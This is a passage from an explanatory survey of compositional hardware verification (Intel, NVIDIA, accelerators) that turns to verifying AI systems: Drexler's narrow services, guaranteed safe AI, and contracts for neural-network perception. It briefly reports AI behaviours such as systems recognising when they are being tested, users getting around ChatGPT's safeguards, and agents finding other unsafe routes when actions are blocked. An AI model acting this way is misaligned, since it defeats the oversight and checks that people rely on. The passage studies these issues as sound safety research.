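The team proved the internal assumptions separately, using an invariant with about 800 parts. The invariant was this large because the chip saves power by stopping the clock in idle circuits, so many facts that would follow automatically if every clock kept running needed their own proofs.

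For the external assumptions, the team instead used automatic translation to produce checkers, which ran alongside the whole-chip simulations and reported any violation. This led to many corrections. Such checks are especially important at Intel because designers optimise their circuits around what they expect the surroundings to do, often until the code is what Kaivola and colleagues call "almost wrong".

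In terms of the basic rule, the team had proved ⟨A⟩ cluster ⟨P⟩ but had only test evidence that the rest of the chip satisfied A. A scheduling mistake elsewhere could have broken an assumption in a rare situation that no simulation reached, and every proof about the execution cluster would still have passed.

The proofs missed five bugs that the team later learned about.

| Bug | Where it appeared | Why the proofs missed it |
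| --- | --- | --- |
| A store signalled an event incorrectly for negative infinity | Manufactured chip | The specification allowed either behaviour |
| Two threads sent a mode bit at once, and one value was lost | Manufactured chip | Nobody had verified that logic before manufacture |
| Certain memory accesses caused the wrong kind of fault | Manufactured chip | The cluster followed its protocol, but the protocol was wrong |
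| Some floating-point operations set a flag incorrectly | Whole-chip tests | The RTL and the specification both missed the same design change |
| Reading certain constants corrupted the flags of a later comparison | Whole-chip tests | Nobody had yet done the relevant proof |

Three of these came from wrong or incomplete specifications, two from proofs that the team finished too late, and none from an error in the proof method. The wrong fault is the most instructive case for contracts. The execution cluster correctly implemented its agreement with the memory cluster, but following that agreement did not make the processor behave as it was supposed to. Checking each cluster more carefully against the agreement would not have revealed the problem.

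The execution cluster had fewer bugs in manufactured chips than any other cluster. This is good evidence that proofs can replace most testing of a large block, but weaker evidence that they work better than testing in general, because the clusters do different jobs. Execution units consist mostly of self-contained pipelines, which suit symbolic simulation, and the team could reuse proofs and methods from several earlier processors.

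Kaivola and colleagues also explain why doing a few proofs saves little testing. Engineers list interesting situations to test, hoping the tests will also exercise situations they forgot. If they skipped the tests for situations covered by a proof, the remaining tests might miss the forgotten ones, so they have to run all the tests anyway. Intel saved testing effort only by switching almost completely from testing to proof for a whole cluster.

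### A network on a chip

The execution cluster was a single, very large block. *Hierarchical Formal Verification and Progress Checking of Network-On-Chip Design* (Roy, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA project that verified several levels of a design, each built from the one below. The design is a network that carries packets between processor cores, caches and memory. It is a grid of nodes, each containing several switches, and each switch contains queues and arbiters. A sender may transmit a packet only if it has a credit, which represents a free place at the receiver. Credits play the same role here as the `free` counter did for the producer and the buffer.

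The team checked the switches and their parts on the original RTL. To check a node, it replaced the switches with an abstract model, and to check the grid it replaced the nodes as well. Different groups could work on all the levels at the same time. The abstract switch has to satisfy these conditions:

- A packet leaves only if it has entered.
- The switch never holds more packets than the credits allow.
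- Packets with the same source and destination leave in order, with their data intact.
- A waiting packet eventually leaves.

The model doesn't specify how the real switch does any of this. The team generally wrote such models to allow more behaviour than the RTL does. For example, a modelled arbiter may take any amount of time to grant a request.

| Type of node | Registers with real switches | Registers with abstract switches |
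| --- | --- | --- |
| Auxiliary | 19,000 | 11,000 |
| Bridge | 203,000 | 75,000 |
| Cache | 69,000 | 42,000 |
| Memory | 13,000 | 10,000 |

The switch contracts alone removed between about a quarter and two thirds of the registers. The remaining designs were still large, and the team also reduced the number of ports and credits and used a much smaller grid to represent the real one. Proofs about the reduced design don't automatically apply at full size, and they could miss a bug that appears only when every port is in use.

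The team asserted the switch assumptions on the real switch RTL, where a formal tool tried to prove them, and also ran them as checkers in simulations of the top-level design. Some assumptions failed at first because they were wrong. Simulation found violations quickly, and the formal tool could then prove that none were left, except where it finished only a bounded check.

The last condition on the switch is a liveness property, so it needs the same care as the AXI4 example. The published code also writes "eventually" as `##[0:$]`, the form that is always true under the 2009 SystemVerilog standard. If NVIDIA's tool followed that standard, the check on the switch could not fail and the assumption added nothing to the proof about the node. Roy and colleagues do not say how their tool interpreted it.

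For the nodes, the team wrote more than 1,300 constraints and 1,700 properties, and found over 80 issues and bugs that simulation had missed. One was in an arbiter that should have divided packets evenly between two channels. It did so when all the packets were of types A and B, so a test with only those two types would have passed. But when there were also packets of type C, which had a different destination, the arbiter sent every type B packet through the same channel.

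Roy and colleagues were close to their targets for approving the design but did not yet have final numbers. The targets included at least 90% formal coverage, which they measured separately at each level, and at least 70% for the required proof depth. They do not report how much effort verification took or how many bugs reached silicon, so nobody can compare their results directly with Intel's.

### Accelerators that were too large to verify whole

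Neither company reports trying the same proof on both the undivided design and its parts. *Hierarchical Formal Verification of Hardware* (2025) includes such a comparison for complex modules in two deep-learning accelerators, FlexASR and NVDLA. Verification did not finish on the undivided modules, but it succeeded when the researchers worked up through the design's own hierarchy.

Their specifications are written as instruction-level abstractions, which treat each command at a module's interface as an instruction and define how it changes the module's state. The tool checks that the RTL of each component refines its specification, and separately checks that connected components communicate correctly. If all checks pass, the connected RTL refines the connected specifications. Those specifications then serve as the implementation at the next level up, so the researchers can repeat the process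 there without going back to the RTL.

This is closer to the theory of contracts than Intel's method is, because proofs connect the levels. It also qualifies the discouraging results of Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke, because the researchers here followed boundaries the designers had chosen and fully described the components on each side. But they verified only modules, and a finished accelerator also depends on everything around them.

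### What functional contracts leave out

A chip can satisfy all the contracts so far and still fail, because they are functional, meaning they constrain only the values on signals and the order or cycle in which those values appear.

One reason is timing. RTL describes a chip as if every signal settles before the next clock tick. If a signal passes through too many gates, a register may store the wrong value even though the RTL is correct. Connecting two blocks can create a path that is too slow, even when each block is fast enough alone. Engineers look for such paths with separate tools. At Intel, roughly the second half of the work before manufacture focuses on timing and physical design.

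RTL also contains no voltages or temperatures. Two blocks may each stay within their power limits but draw too much current when both are active. Power-saving circuits can affect functional behaviour as well, which is why Intel's invariant needed so many parts.

Functional contracts can partly account for contention for shared resources. Suppose a memory answers in 10 cycles when one block uses it, and an engineer verifies each of four blocks assuming it always answers that fast. When all four send a request together, the last may have to wait 40 cycles. Composing the contracts would expose the mistake, but only if the memory's contract gave a waiting time for four users. A weaker contract, which guarantees only that the memory eventually answers, is easier to prove and reuse, but it doesn't limit the delay. NVIDIA's abstract arbiter may take any amount of time, so it doesn't limit the delay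 either. The team left congestion and performance to be addressed at the level of the whole grid.

### Secrets in the unused bits

Information leaks are harder to rule out with a contract because they may not be visible in any single trace. Suppose a contract allows a block to put any value in the unused half of a result. A block that always writes 0 there satisfies the contract, but so does one that writes part of a password, so replacing the first with the second would pass a refinement check. The leak becomes visible only when one compares traces and sees that the value depends on the password.

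*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) reports real security leaks in an Intel execution cluster. Intel had formally verified the data-processing circuits of every Core execution cluster since 2005, so the case was about as favourable to functional verification as possible.

They illustrate the problem with a small circuit that handles both 16-bit and 8-bit operations. To save power, it stops the clock for the upper half of the data during 8-bit operations. A 16-bit operation with the operand 0x215A (hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits) leaves 0x21 in an internal register. The next operation uses only 8 bits and correctly computes 0xB3, but the old upper half is still there, so the circuit outputs 0x21B3. If the specification of the 8-bit operation ignores the upper half, the functional proof passes even though the output contains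 part of the previous operation's data.

The execution cluster has no information about which data is secret. Bar Kama and Kaivola therefore required every microinstruction's result to depend only on that microinstruction's own inputs. Symbolic simulation makes this easy to check because each variable's name shows which signal it came from and when. If the formula for an output contains a variable that isn't one of the inputs, data may have leaked. If an output is undefined, the researchers also have to trace the source of the undefined value.

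The cluster had about 5,000 microinstructions, of which about 2,000 used the output buses that Bar Kama and Kaivola examined. For 89.4% of those 2,000, the existing specification defined the whole result, so the functional proof already ruled out this kind of leak. The other 10.6% had some unspecified output. Most of these passed the new check, but roughly 44 microinstructions, or 2.2% of the 2,000, failed. Bar Kama and Kaivola traced the failures to several previously unknown mechanisms. They found the first within a month and finished in about two, largely because they could reuse Intel's existing proofs.

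Intel dealt with these potential leaks at the cluster's boundary before the final product, so they did not become security holes for users. The simplest remedy was to make the microinstruction write zeros to the unspecified bits. That turns the missing requirement into an ordinary functional guarantee, which the existing tools can prove.

The check covered only data on the output buses. An attacker may also learn something from how long an operation takes, as in the Spectre and Meltdown attacks that prompted this work. Researchers at Stanford's High Assurance Computer Architectures Lab have developed SynthLC, which checks RTL against separate contracts for such side channels, and other tools for memory-ordering rules. A chip may therefore need several contracts for the same interface, each covering a different kind of failure.

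### Chips that work the first time

In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of the 320 participants working on custom chips, or about 16 people, reported that a new chip worked the first time it was manufactured, down from 14.4% in 2024. One might hope to see the benefit of block-by-block verification in this rate. Siemens sponsors the survey, which Wilson Research Group conducts, and also sells verification tools.

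The figure was 33% in 2016, but the way the survey recruits participants changed in 2024. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* therefore warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent. The fall since 2024 is unaffected, because both surveys recruited participants the same way.

None of this shows whether contracts help. The survey counts the use of formal tools, and SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that 35% of designs used formal property checking in 2022. But a team can use a formal tool on one small block without ever proving that the other blocks satisfy its assumptions. Chips also need new versions because of problems that functional contracts don't cover, such as those with firmware, power and clocking.

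Comparing teams that do and don't use formal tools would not settle the matter either, because the two groups probably build different chips and have different amounts of experience. Surprisingly, Siemens found in its 2014 and 2016 surveys that smaller designs were less likely to work the first time. Presumably this is because companies with large designs tend to have more experienced teams, since making a chip smaller seems unlikely to make it worse.

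Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* suggests that the hardest failures increasingly arise when separately verified assumptions are combined in the finished system. Intel's wrong fault was a bug of this kind, but the survey does not establish what caused the decline in first-time success. First-time success is also a coarse measure. The Core i7 execution cluster would have counted as a failure because Intel had to fix three bugs in it after the first chips came back, even though it had the fewest such bugs of any cluster in the processor.

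## The proposal to verify AI systems as sets of narrow services

Intel and NVIDIA could verify their designs in parts because engineers had already divided each chip into blocks to build it. A single AI model that plans, writes code, answers questions and spends money has no such divisions for a verification team to use. But Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI could instead be a set of narrow services, a structure much more like a chip's.

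### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was mostly responding to researchers who pictured advanced AI as a single agent pursuing goals in the world. He starts instead from services, which are tasks that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person or another program, and a high-level service does much of its work by calling narrower ones. Developing a new service is also a service, so the collection can grow to cover any task even though no single component does everything. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services.

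Drexler's standard example is translation. The service takes in text, returns a translation, and is done. A very good translator may need to know a lot of history and chemistry, so a service can have broad knowledge and still perform a narrow task. He expects developers to set bounds on a task's purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects, much as today's self-driving software drives particular cars, usually on particular streets.

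Drexler also expects the components to remain opaque, so he proposes controlling them at their interfaces. Developers can choose what information a service receives, what it keeps between tasks and which other services it can call. Some of these limits apply however the components encode their messages, because a component "cannot transfer information that it does not have". This resembles Intel's leak check, although Intel could trace each bit of a result back to its source. Drexler concedes that a capable system may infer some information it was never given. Developers can also monitor the calls between services. A system that organises food production would normally call services for cooking and delivery, but a call to one that helps synthesise neurotoxins should trigger a warning.

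Drexler describes three ways for people to oversee AI research. They can participate in the work, guide it by setting objectives and judging results, or monitor it for signs of danger. Only participation might delay the work, and Drexler notes that it can also help. In applications such as engineering design, he treats oversight as part of the service, since the purpose is to give people what they want. He adds that giving people what they want is not enough, because they may want things that harm them.

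Drexler says that his measures reduce the problem of controlling a general-purpose agent but don't solve it, and he offers no proof of safety. He also calls for further study of whether services that work closely together could start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. He notes that developers of translation systems never write "a formal specification of what it means to translate a language", and he sees no need for one, because the training data and performance measures define the task implicitly. Without a formal specification, though, an engineer who wanted to verify such a service would have no guarantee to prove.

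Other researchers have claimed that one could prove a whole system safe by verifying its parts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this idea by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. It starts with simple devices such as sensors, memories and processors, each with a proof that it meets its specification. Engineers combine these into larger and larger systems, and verify each system by verifying its components. This essentially extends the method used for chips to everything an AI system runs on.

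### From blocks to services

The chip terms translate fairly directly:

| On a chip | In a system of AI services |
| --- | --- |
| Block | Service |
| Signals that follow a protocol | Messages in a declared format |
| Contract | Specification of what the service may receive and must return |
| RTL | Program code, or the learned numbers inside a trained model |
| Black-boxing a block | Letting a service return any reply that its specification allows |
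| Property of the chip | Safety claim about the whole system |

The weakest match is between signals and messages. A one-bit signal is 0 or 1, so an engineer can consider everything a neighbouring block might send. A message with a free-text field may contain a secret, a lie or an instruction to the service that reads it. A strict format, such as an item number and an amount in cents, restores much of a signal's simplicity, but many useful services need to exchange more.

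### A purchasing system with a spending limit

Suppose a household gives an AI system a budget of $100. A language-model planner turns requests such as "get me a quiet desk fan" into orders. A price-lookup service finds offers, and a payment service pays for them. The household wants a guarantee that the system never spends more than $100.

The payment service can be an ordinary program. It keeps a running total called `spent`, in cents, which starts at 0. It handles one request at a time, in three steps:

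1. Refuse the request unless `amount` is a positive whole number.
2. Refuse it if `spent + amount > 10000`.
3. Add `amount` to `spent`, and then instruct the bank to pay exactly that amount.

The proof is by induction. `spent` starts at 0. Only step 3 changes it, and the program reaches step 3 only if the new total is at most 10,000, so `spent` never exceeds 10,000. Since the program counts every payment before making it, the payments never add up to more than `spent`, and the household never pays more than $100.

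This proof doesn't depend on the planner, whose contract, (true, true), assumes nothing and guarantees nothing. The limit holds even if the planner misinterprets the request, relies on a fraudulent website or tries to empty the account in a thousand small payments.

The proof doesn't need an assumption about the price-lookup service either, but only because the program checks the amount it is about to pay. If the program instead checked the advertised price and then let the shop charge the household's card, the proof would need the assumption that no shop ever charges more than its advertised price, and somebody would have to prove that assumption.

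Even a program this short is easy to get wrong. Without step 1, a request to pay −$500 would lower `spent` and allow $600 of purchases. If the program handled two $30 requests at once, it could check each against a `spent` of $60 and approve both because $90 is acceptable, and the household would pay $120. A model checker would find both mistakes quickly.

No similar proof exists for the claim that the system buys what the user wanted. An engineer could replace "quiet" with "listed at under 40 decibels" and have the program check the listing. The proof would then cover only the listed noise level, and the system could still buy a quiet fan that is too weak to cool anyone. More conditions would help, but no message contains a value for what the user wanted, and she may not know it herself until the fan arrives.

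The engineer can partly address this by making the program refuse every payment unless the user has confirmed the exact item, seller and price. This is about as easy to prove as the spending limit. It replaces "what the user wanted" with "what the user approved", and assumes that she reads the order before she confirms it.

The spending limit also doesn't ensure that the system is useful, since a system that never buys anything satisfies it. This can be a serious problem in practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of AI agents that carry out transactions. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, and the agents found other unsafe routes. Nobody has independently replicated the result.

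### What composition needs

The basic proof rule extends to a system with any number of components. Let S be the set of traces that the running system can really produce, and let W be the set of traces that the outside world allows. Component i has the contract (Aᵢ, Gᵢ), and Mᵢ is the set of traces that it allows. The argument is

S ⊆ M₁ ∩ … ∩ Mₙ ∩ W

M₁ ∩ … ∩ Mₙ ∩ W ⊆ Aᵢ, for every i

Mᵢ ∩ Aᵢ ⊆ Gᵢ, for every i

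G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ ⊆ P

therefore S ⊆ P

For these lines to be true of a real system, and for anyone to be able to show it, six conditions have to hold.

1. The components interact only through their declared interfaces. If the planner finds a saved card number in a web browser, it can pay a shop without going through the payment service, and S contains traces that the first line leaves out.
2. Each component keeps behaving as it did when somebody checked it. Mᵢ has to describe the version that is running now.
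3. Each contract is precise enough to check. For any trace, there must be a definite answer to whether it satisfies Aᵢ and Gᵢ. "Refuse suspicious payments" doesn't provide one.
4. Each guarantee holds for every permitted input. A thousand ordinary test purchases would never include a payment of −$500.
5. Some component, or the world, discharges every assumption. The payment service assumes that the bank carries out each instruction only once and adds no fees, which nobody can prove by examining the household's software.
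6. The local contracts together imply the global property. If the household sets up a second purchasing system with its own $100 limit, both can keep their contracts while the household spends $200.

Manufacturing fixes a chip's wires and logic, so chip designers get most of the first two conditions with little extra work. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which violates the first condition. In software, unlike in chips, somebody has to build the isolation and control the updates.

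Drexler's model helps most with these two conditions. He restricts what each service can reach, and he separates learning from use, so that each released version can be "a fixed, stable software object". Developers would still upgrade the services regularly, and each upgrade would need a new check. For the third and fourth conditions he relies on training objectives and tests, which do not prove that the conditions hold. His worry about unplanned agent-like behaviour concerns the sixth condition, since every service might do its own job properly while the combination does something nobody intended.

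To prove the spending limit, only the payment program has to meet the third and fourth conditions. The first condition is enough for the planner, because the proof works for any planner that can pay only through the payment program. A system can therefore contain components that nobody knows how to specify, as long as the property being proved depends on a small part that somebody can specify. If the property depends on what a neural network or language model decides, that component has to meet the third and fourth conditions too, which is much harder.

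### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose three parts for any AI system that needs a strong guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. In contract terms, the world model is the assumption and the specification is the guarantee. This makes the fifth condition central to the programme and open to inspection.

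They first argue that testing has limits. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Tests are also weak evidence about a system that can recognise when it is being tested, or about inputs that attackers have not yet invented.

They then argue that proofs may become much easier to produce. Finding a proof takes scarce expert labour, but a few hundred lines of code can check one. An untrusted AI system could therefore search for proofs and leave the checking to that code, just as a solver checks the contracts that language models now propose for chips. They suggest training such a system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would learn little about the outside world.

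They also have an answer for components without specifications. Nobody can write down exactly what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but engineers can specify that the car must not hit one. Dalrymple and colleagues cite methods that start from such a system-level property and infer contracts for the components. They add that safety is often easier to define for a task-specific service than for a general assistant, which is a point in favour of Drexler's architecture. (They also credit a later proposal of his, the Open Agency Model, which separates specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution.)

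### Modelling the world and defining harm

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that the real world rarely fits a set of symbolic rules. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete rule sets, and even with them, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson says engineers have understood such limits for decades, and is puzzled that leading supporters of the approach have mostly dismissed them.

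Dickson's objection is much stronger against some goals than others. Dalrymple and colleagues include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the tasks that need no complex specification. If the synthesiser only has to reject sequences on a fixed list, the proof is similar to the one for the spending limit. But in a more ambitious example, they want an AI system to reject any sequence that could help to produce something harmful. The objection applies fully there, because the world model has to predict from a molecule's structure whether it can cause disease.

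They offer several replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The guarantee can weaken quickly. For a system that takes one step per second, with an ε of one in a million, the bound is about 92% after a day and about 7% after 30 days. A useful long-term guarantee therefore needs an extremely accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system only for a limited time and monitoring it for signs that the model is wrong. For systems that cannot safely just stop, such as a moving car, they want a trustworthy backup to take over.

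The model treats people much like a black-boxed block. It allows a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the proof has to cover all of them. But if the set includes pedestrians stepping into the road at any moment, a car can be proved safe only if it hardly moves. Engineers have to exclude some behaviours to get a usable car, and each exclusion is an assumption about people that may be wrong.

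Another reply is that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because the system's predictions might come from a network that people can't read or verifiers analyse. Dalrymple and colleagues think there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in models of human behaviour. A system can also do great damage by accident, without predicting anything well.

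They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Intel's experience with chips supports this, since it corrected many wrong assumptions after writing them down and checking them in simulation. But explicit assumptions can still be false, so this is a better argument for writing world models than for trusting the proofs that depend on them.

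Even a perfect world model would not define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. An engineer could substitute something measurable, but a system that optimises hard for the substitute may find cases where it does not match real harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deliberately strict specifications, specifications learned from data, and AI systems that criticise proposed specifications, and they acknowledge serious difficulties with the first two.

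Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one approach among several, but thinks many papers on it substantially over-claim. A talk by Tegmark, *Provably Safe AI*, shows how far claims can exceed what has been proved. He describes a program that analyzes a trained black box, extracts the algorithm it has learned for adding numbers and rewrites it in Python. His group then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but uses it to help defend a proposal to outlaw artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds. Extracting the algorithm automatically is impressive, and might eventually work for much larger ones. But addition has an exact one-line definition, so the example doesn't address the problem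 of specifying harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that partial results would be valuable even if their most ambitious proposals fail. They mention computers that only people with the right credentials can log in to, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted location or that its owners can shut down remotely. Engineers can state these properties in terms of what the machine itself measures or controls, as they can with the spending limit.

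## Neural networks as components

The household's spending limit was easy to prove because it did not depend on the planner's decisions. It is harder to prove that an aircraft steering by camera will stay on the taxiway, because that depends directly on a neural network's output for each image. The network therefore needs a contract, but nobody knows how to write one.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, point out that researchers have no agreed definition of correctness for a perception network. They cannot specify what it means to see a runway correctly or to recognise a pedestrian. The assumption, which would describe the images the network can receive, is no easier to write than the guarantee. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers between 0 and 255, so there are 256^1,800,000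 possible images, a number with more than four million digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera would ever record, but no formula picks out the rest.

People often leave this part of the contract unstated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a study of the assumptions behind guarantees for software that controls physical machinery, found that explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare. Many analyses seemed to assume accurate sensing.

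### Proving something about the network

An engineer can try to prove that the network behaves well on part of its input space. In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues described a method that finds training examples that lie close together and have the same correct label. A solver then tries to prove that the network gives this label everywhere in the region around them. They applied the method to a network that advises drones how to turn to avoid a collision. They report that the solver proved the network was always right in 125 regions and never gave one particular wrong answer in another 52.

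Each region gives a contract that if an input lies in the region, the network outputs the region's label. Inputs outside the regions have no contract, so the researchers proposed run-time guards that detect them and trigger a fail-safe action.

The collision network takes only five numbers as input, whereas a camera image has 1.8 million. One way around this is to replace the camera with a second network that generates the images. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) does this for an aircraft-taxiing network. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that vary the image. This makes the problem small enough for verification tools, but a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real taxiway may look different.

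### Verifying everything except the network

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues left out an aircraft's camera and neural network, verified the rest of the system, and computed what the network would have to output for the aircraft to be safe.

The example is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line while it taxis. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. A controller then tells the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must always stay within 8 metres of the centre line, with its heading within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

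The conventional part of the system consists of the controller and a model of how the aircraft moves. The researchers grouped positions and headings into intervals. The coarsest version has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (pointing left, straight and right). They first checked that the conventional part is safe if the network's output is always correct, which would reveal any mistakes in the controller itself. Then they allowed any output from the network and applied the weakest-assumption construction.

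| Positions | Possible network reports | States in the conventional part | States in the assumption | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 31 | 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

These times do not depend on the size of the network, because the network is not in the model, but they rise steeply with the number of intervals. Going from 51 to 101 positions multiplies the states of the conventional part by about four and the time by about 28. This model tracks only position and heading, and the researchers acknowledge that a more realistic model of the aircraft would run into state explosion again.

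### Errors that do no harm

The assumption can also provide requirements for individual images. Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centre line and its heading is between 11.66 and 35 degrees to the right. In the coarse model, going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right would break the heading limit. The controller therefore has to turn left, which it does for three of the nine possible reports:

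| Reported position | Reported heading | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Pointing right | Yes |
| Centre | Pointing right | No, but harmless |
| Right | Straight | No, but harmless |

The network must give one of these three reports. If the aircraft is on the right but pointing straight ahead, six of the nine reports are safe. The researchers could compute which reports lead the controller to a safe command by using the controller and the aircraft's motion, so they never had to define "sees the taxiway correctly". Boeing was using the results to help write requirements for the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest training a network against these looser requirements, which might make it better at avoiding the errors that matter, but they had not yet tried it.

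### A monitor in place of a proof

The one-way rule's second premise is that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. The researchers considered this infeasible to prove and instead proposed checking the assumption at run time, with a monitor that checks each report and stops the run if the report breaks the assumption.

This is awkward because the assumption relates the network's reports to the aircraft's true position, which the aircraft does not know and needs the camera to estimate. The researchers therefore computed a version that uses only the reports. The first table shows this version.

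The monitor tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning. This is possible because, in the published model, the starting position is known, each report determines the controller's command, and each command determines where the aircraft goes next. The monitor's seven states are the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach without failing. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the model of the aircraft's motion, and the aircraft would hardly need the camera if dead reckoning were reliable enough for this job. If a crosswind pushes a real aircraft sideways, for example, the monitor's state no longer matches the aircraft's position.

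The researchers also estimated how often the monitor would fire, using a statistical model of TaxiNet based on 11,108 images. When the aircraft is on the left, this model has the network report "centre" 68.1% of the time. That sounds terrible, but if the aircraft is also pointing left, the controller turns right on either report, provided that the network gets the heading right. The monitor fires only if the network reports "centre" and also reports a straight heading, which has a probability of

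0.681 × 0.043 ≈ 2.9%

The looser requirement therefore allows most of the network's errors in this state, but 2.9% is still a high risk for each step. Like the error in a world model, this risk accumulates, so the probability that the monitor has fired tends to 1 as the run gets longer, and a more accurate network only delays this.

The monitor will fire on almost every long run, so what the system does next matters a great deal. In the published model, the system aborts and the run ends. A real aircraft keeps rolling while it brakes, and it may already be near the edge of the taxiway when the monitor fires. The engineer therefore needs another contract, which guarantees that braking from any state where the monitor can fire will stop the aircraft before it leaves the taxiway. An aircraft that is about to land cannot stop, so it needs the kind of trustworthy backup that Dalrymple and colleagues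 asked for. With the monitor, safety depends on the fallback's contract instead of the network's. The monitor does not ensure liveness, since an aircraft that stops every few minutes may never reach the runway.

### Bounding the error

A controller can also keep operating by allowing for the network's likely error. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used data to learn how far a quadcopter's vision readings might be from the true values. For each reading, their method produces a set of values that contains the true one with high probability, and the controller plans for the whole set rather than the single reading. In their experiments, this controller landed the quadcopter safely, while one that ignored the error failed to.

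This is a variation on a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives two conditions for such a contract. It must allow every reading the real network produces, at least over some range of environments, and the system must remain safe whichever allowed readings it receives. An engineer can prove the second condition with ordinary tools, but the evidence for the first comes from data, so its strength depends on the sample.

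Working out the range of environments can be useful in itself, because operators can avoid unsafe conditions once they know about them. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analysed an automatic landing system and a drone that flies through gates. Its algorithm narrows the contract until it finds conditions under which the aircraft can land safely. It can also identify conditions that might make landing unsafe, such as a low sun.

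*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) similarly avoids modelling the images by putting a statistical bound on the error in the network's output. All these methods depend on the output meaning what the controller takes it to mean. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that contracts are not enough if the interface does not preserve this meaning. For example, a network might report an accurate distance from the wrong centre line where a taxiway forks. The number would have the right format and a plausible value, but the controller would steer the aircraft onto the wrong taxiway.

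### Contracts that hold with a certain probability

If the evidence about a component is statistical, its contract should be probabilistic. Such a contract requires A ⇒ G to hold for a randomly chosen trace with probability at least p. Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay published a theory of probabilistic contracts in 2011, before this work on neural networks.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines three kinds of evidence for these contracts. The engineer can supply a proof that the Lean proof checker accepts, simulate the system many times, or assume that a contract holds with some probability, perhaps because a manufacturer guarantees it. The tool produces a bound for the whole system and records which evidence supports each part.

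Evidence from tests also needs a confidence level, because a lucky series of tests can make a bad component look good. If a method gives a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence, the bound will be correct at least 99.9% of the time that somebody uses the method. When the tool combines two contracts with bounds p₁ and p₂ and confidences c₁ and c₂, the result has

probability: p₁ + p₂ − 1

confidence: c₁ × c₂

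The second line requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent, which the researchers state as an assumption.

Their main example is an emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the car in front is wide enough, and that the laser is equally accurate in clear weather. The camera has no guarantee. If two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the truth, the median is too, however wrong the third is. So when the car in front is wide enough and the weather is clear, the camera can have an empty contract, like the planner in the purchasing system.

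These conditions covered 35% of the simulated scenes, so the researchers could spend their whole testing budget on the other 65%. After eight hours, the bound for the perception system was 95.59%. They assumed that the brakes work as specified with a probability of at least 99%, which gave

0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 94.59%

for the whole car, at 99.8% confidence. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, eight hours of testing gave only 91.55%. In a second example, a drone flies along a wall in the wind. There the bound was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% from testing alone, which had consisted of 1,752 simulated flights without a failure.

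Proofs and tests can be combined soundly, and the combination can be better than tests alone. The examples are much weaker evidence about neural networks, because the "camera" in the braking example contains no network and just adds random noise to the true distance. The researchers chose the sensor guarantees as assumptions for the example. The bounds also apply only to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The braking system is not ready for the road either, since it might get too close in 5.4% of cases.

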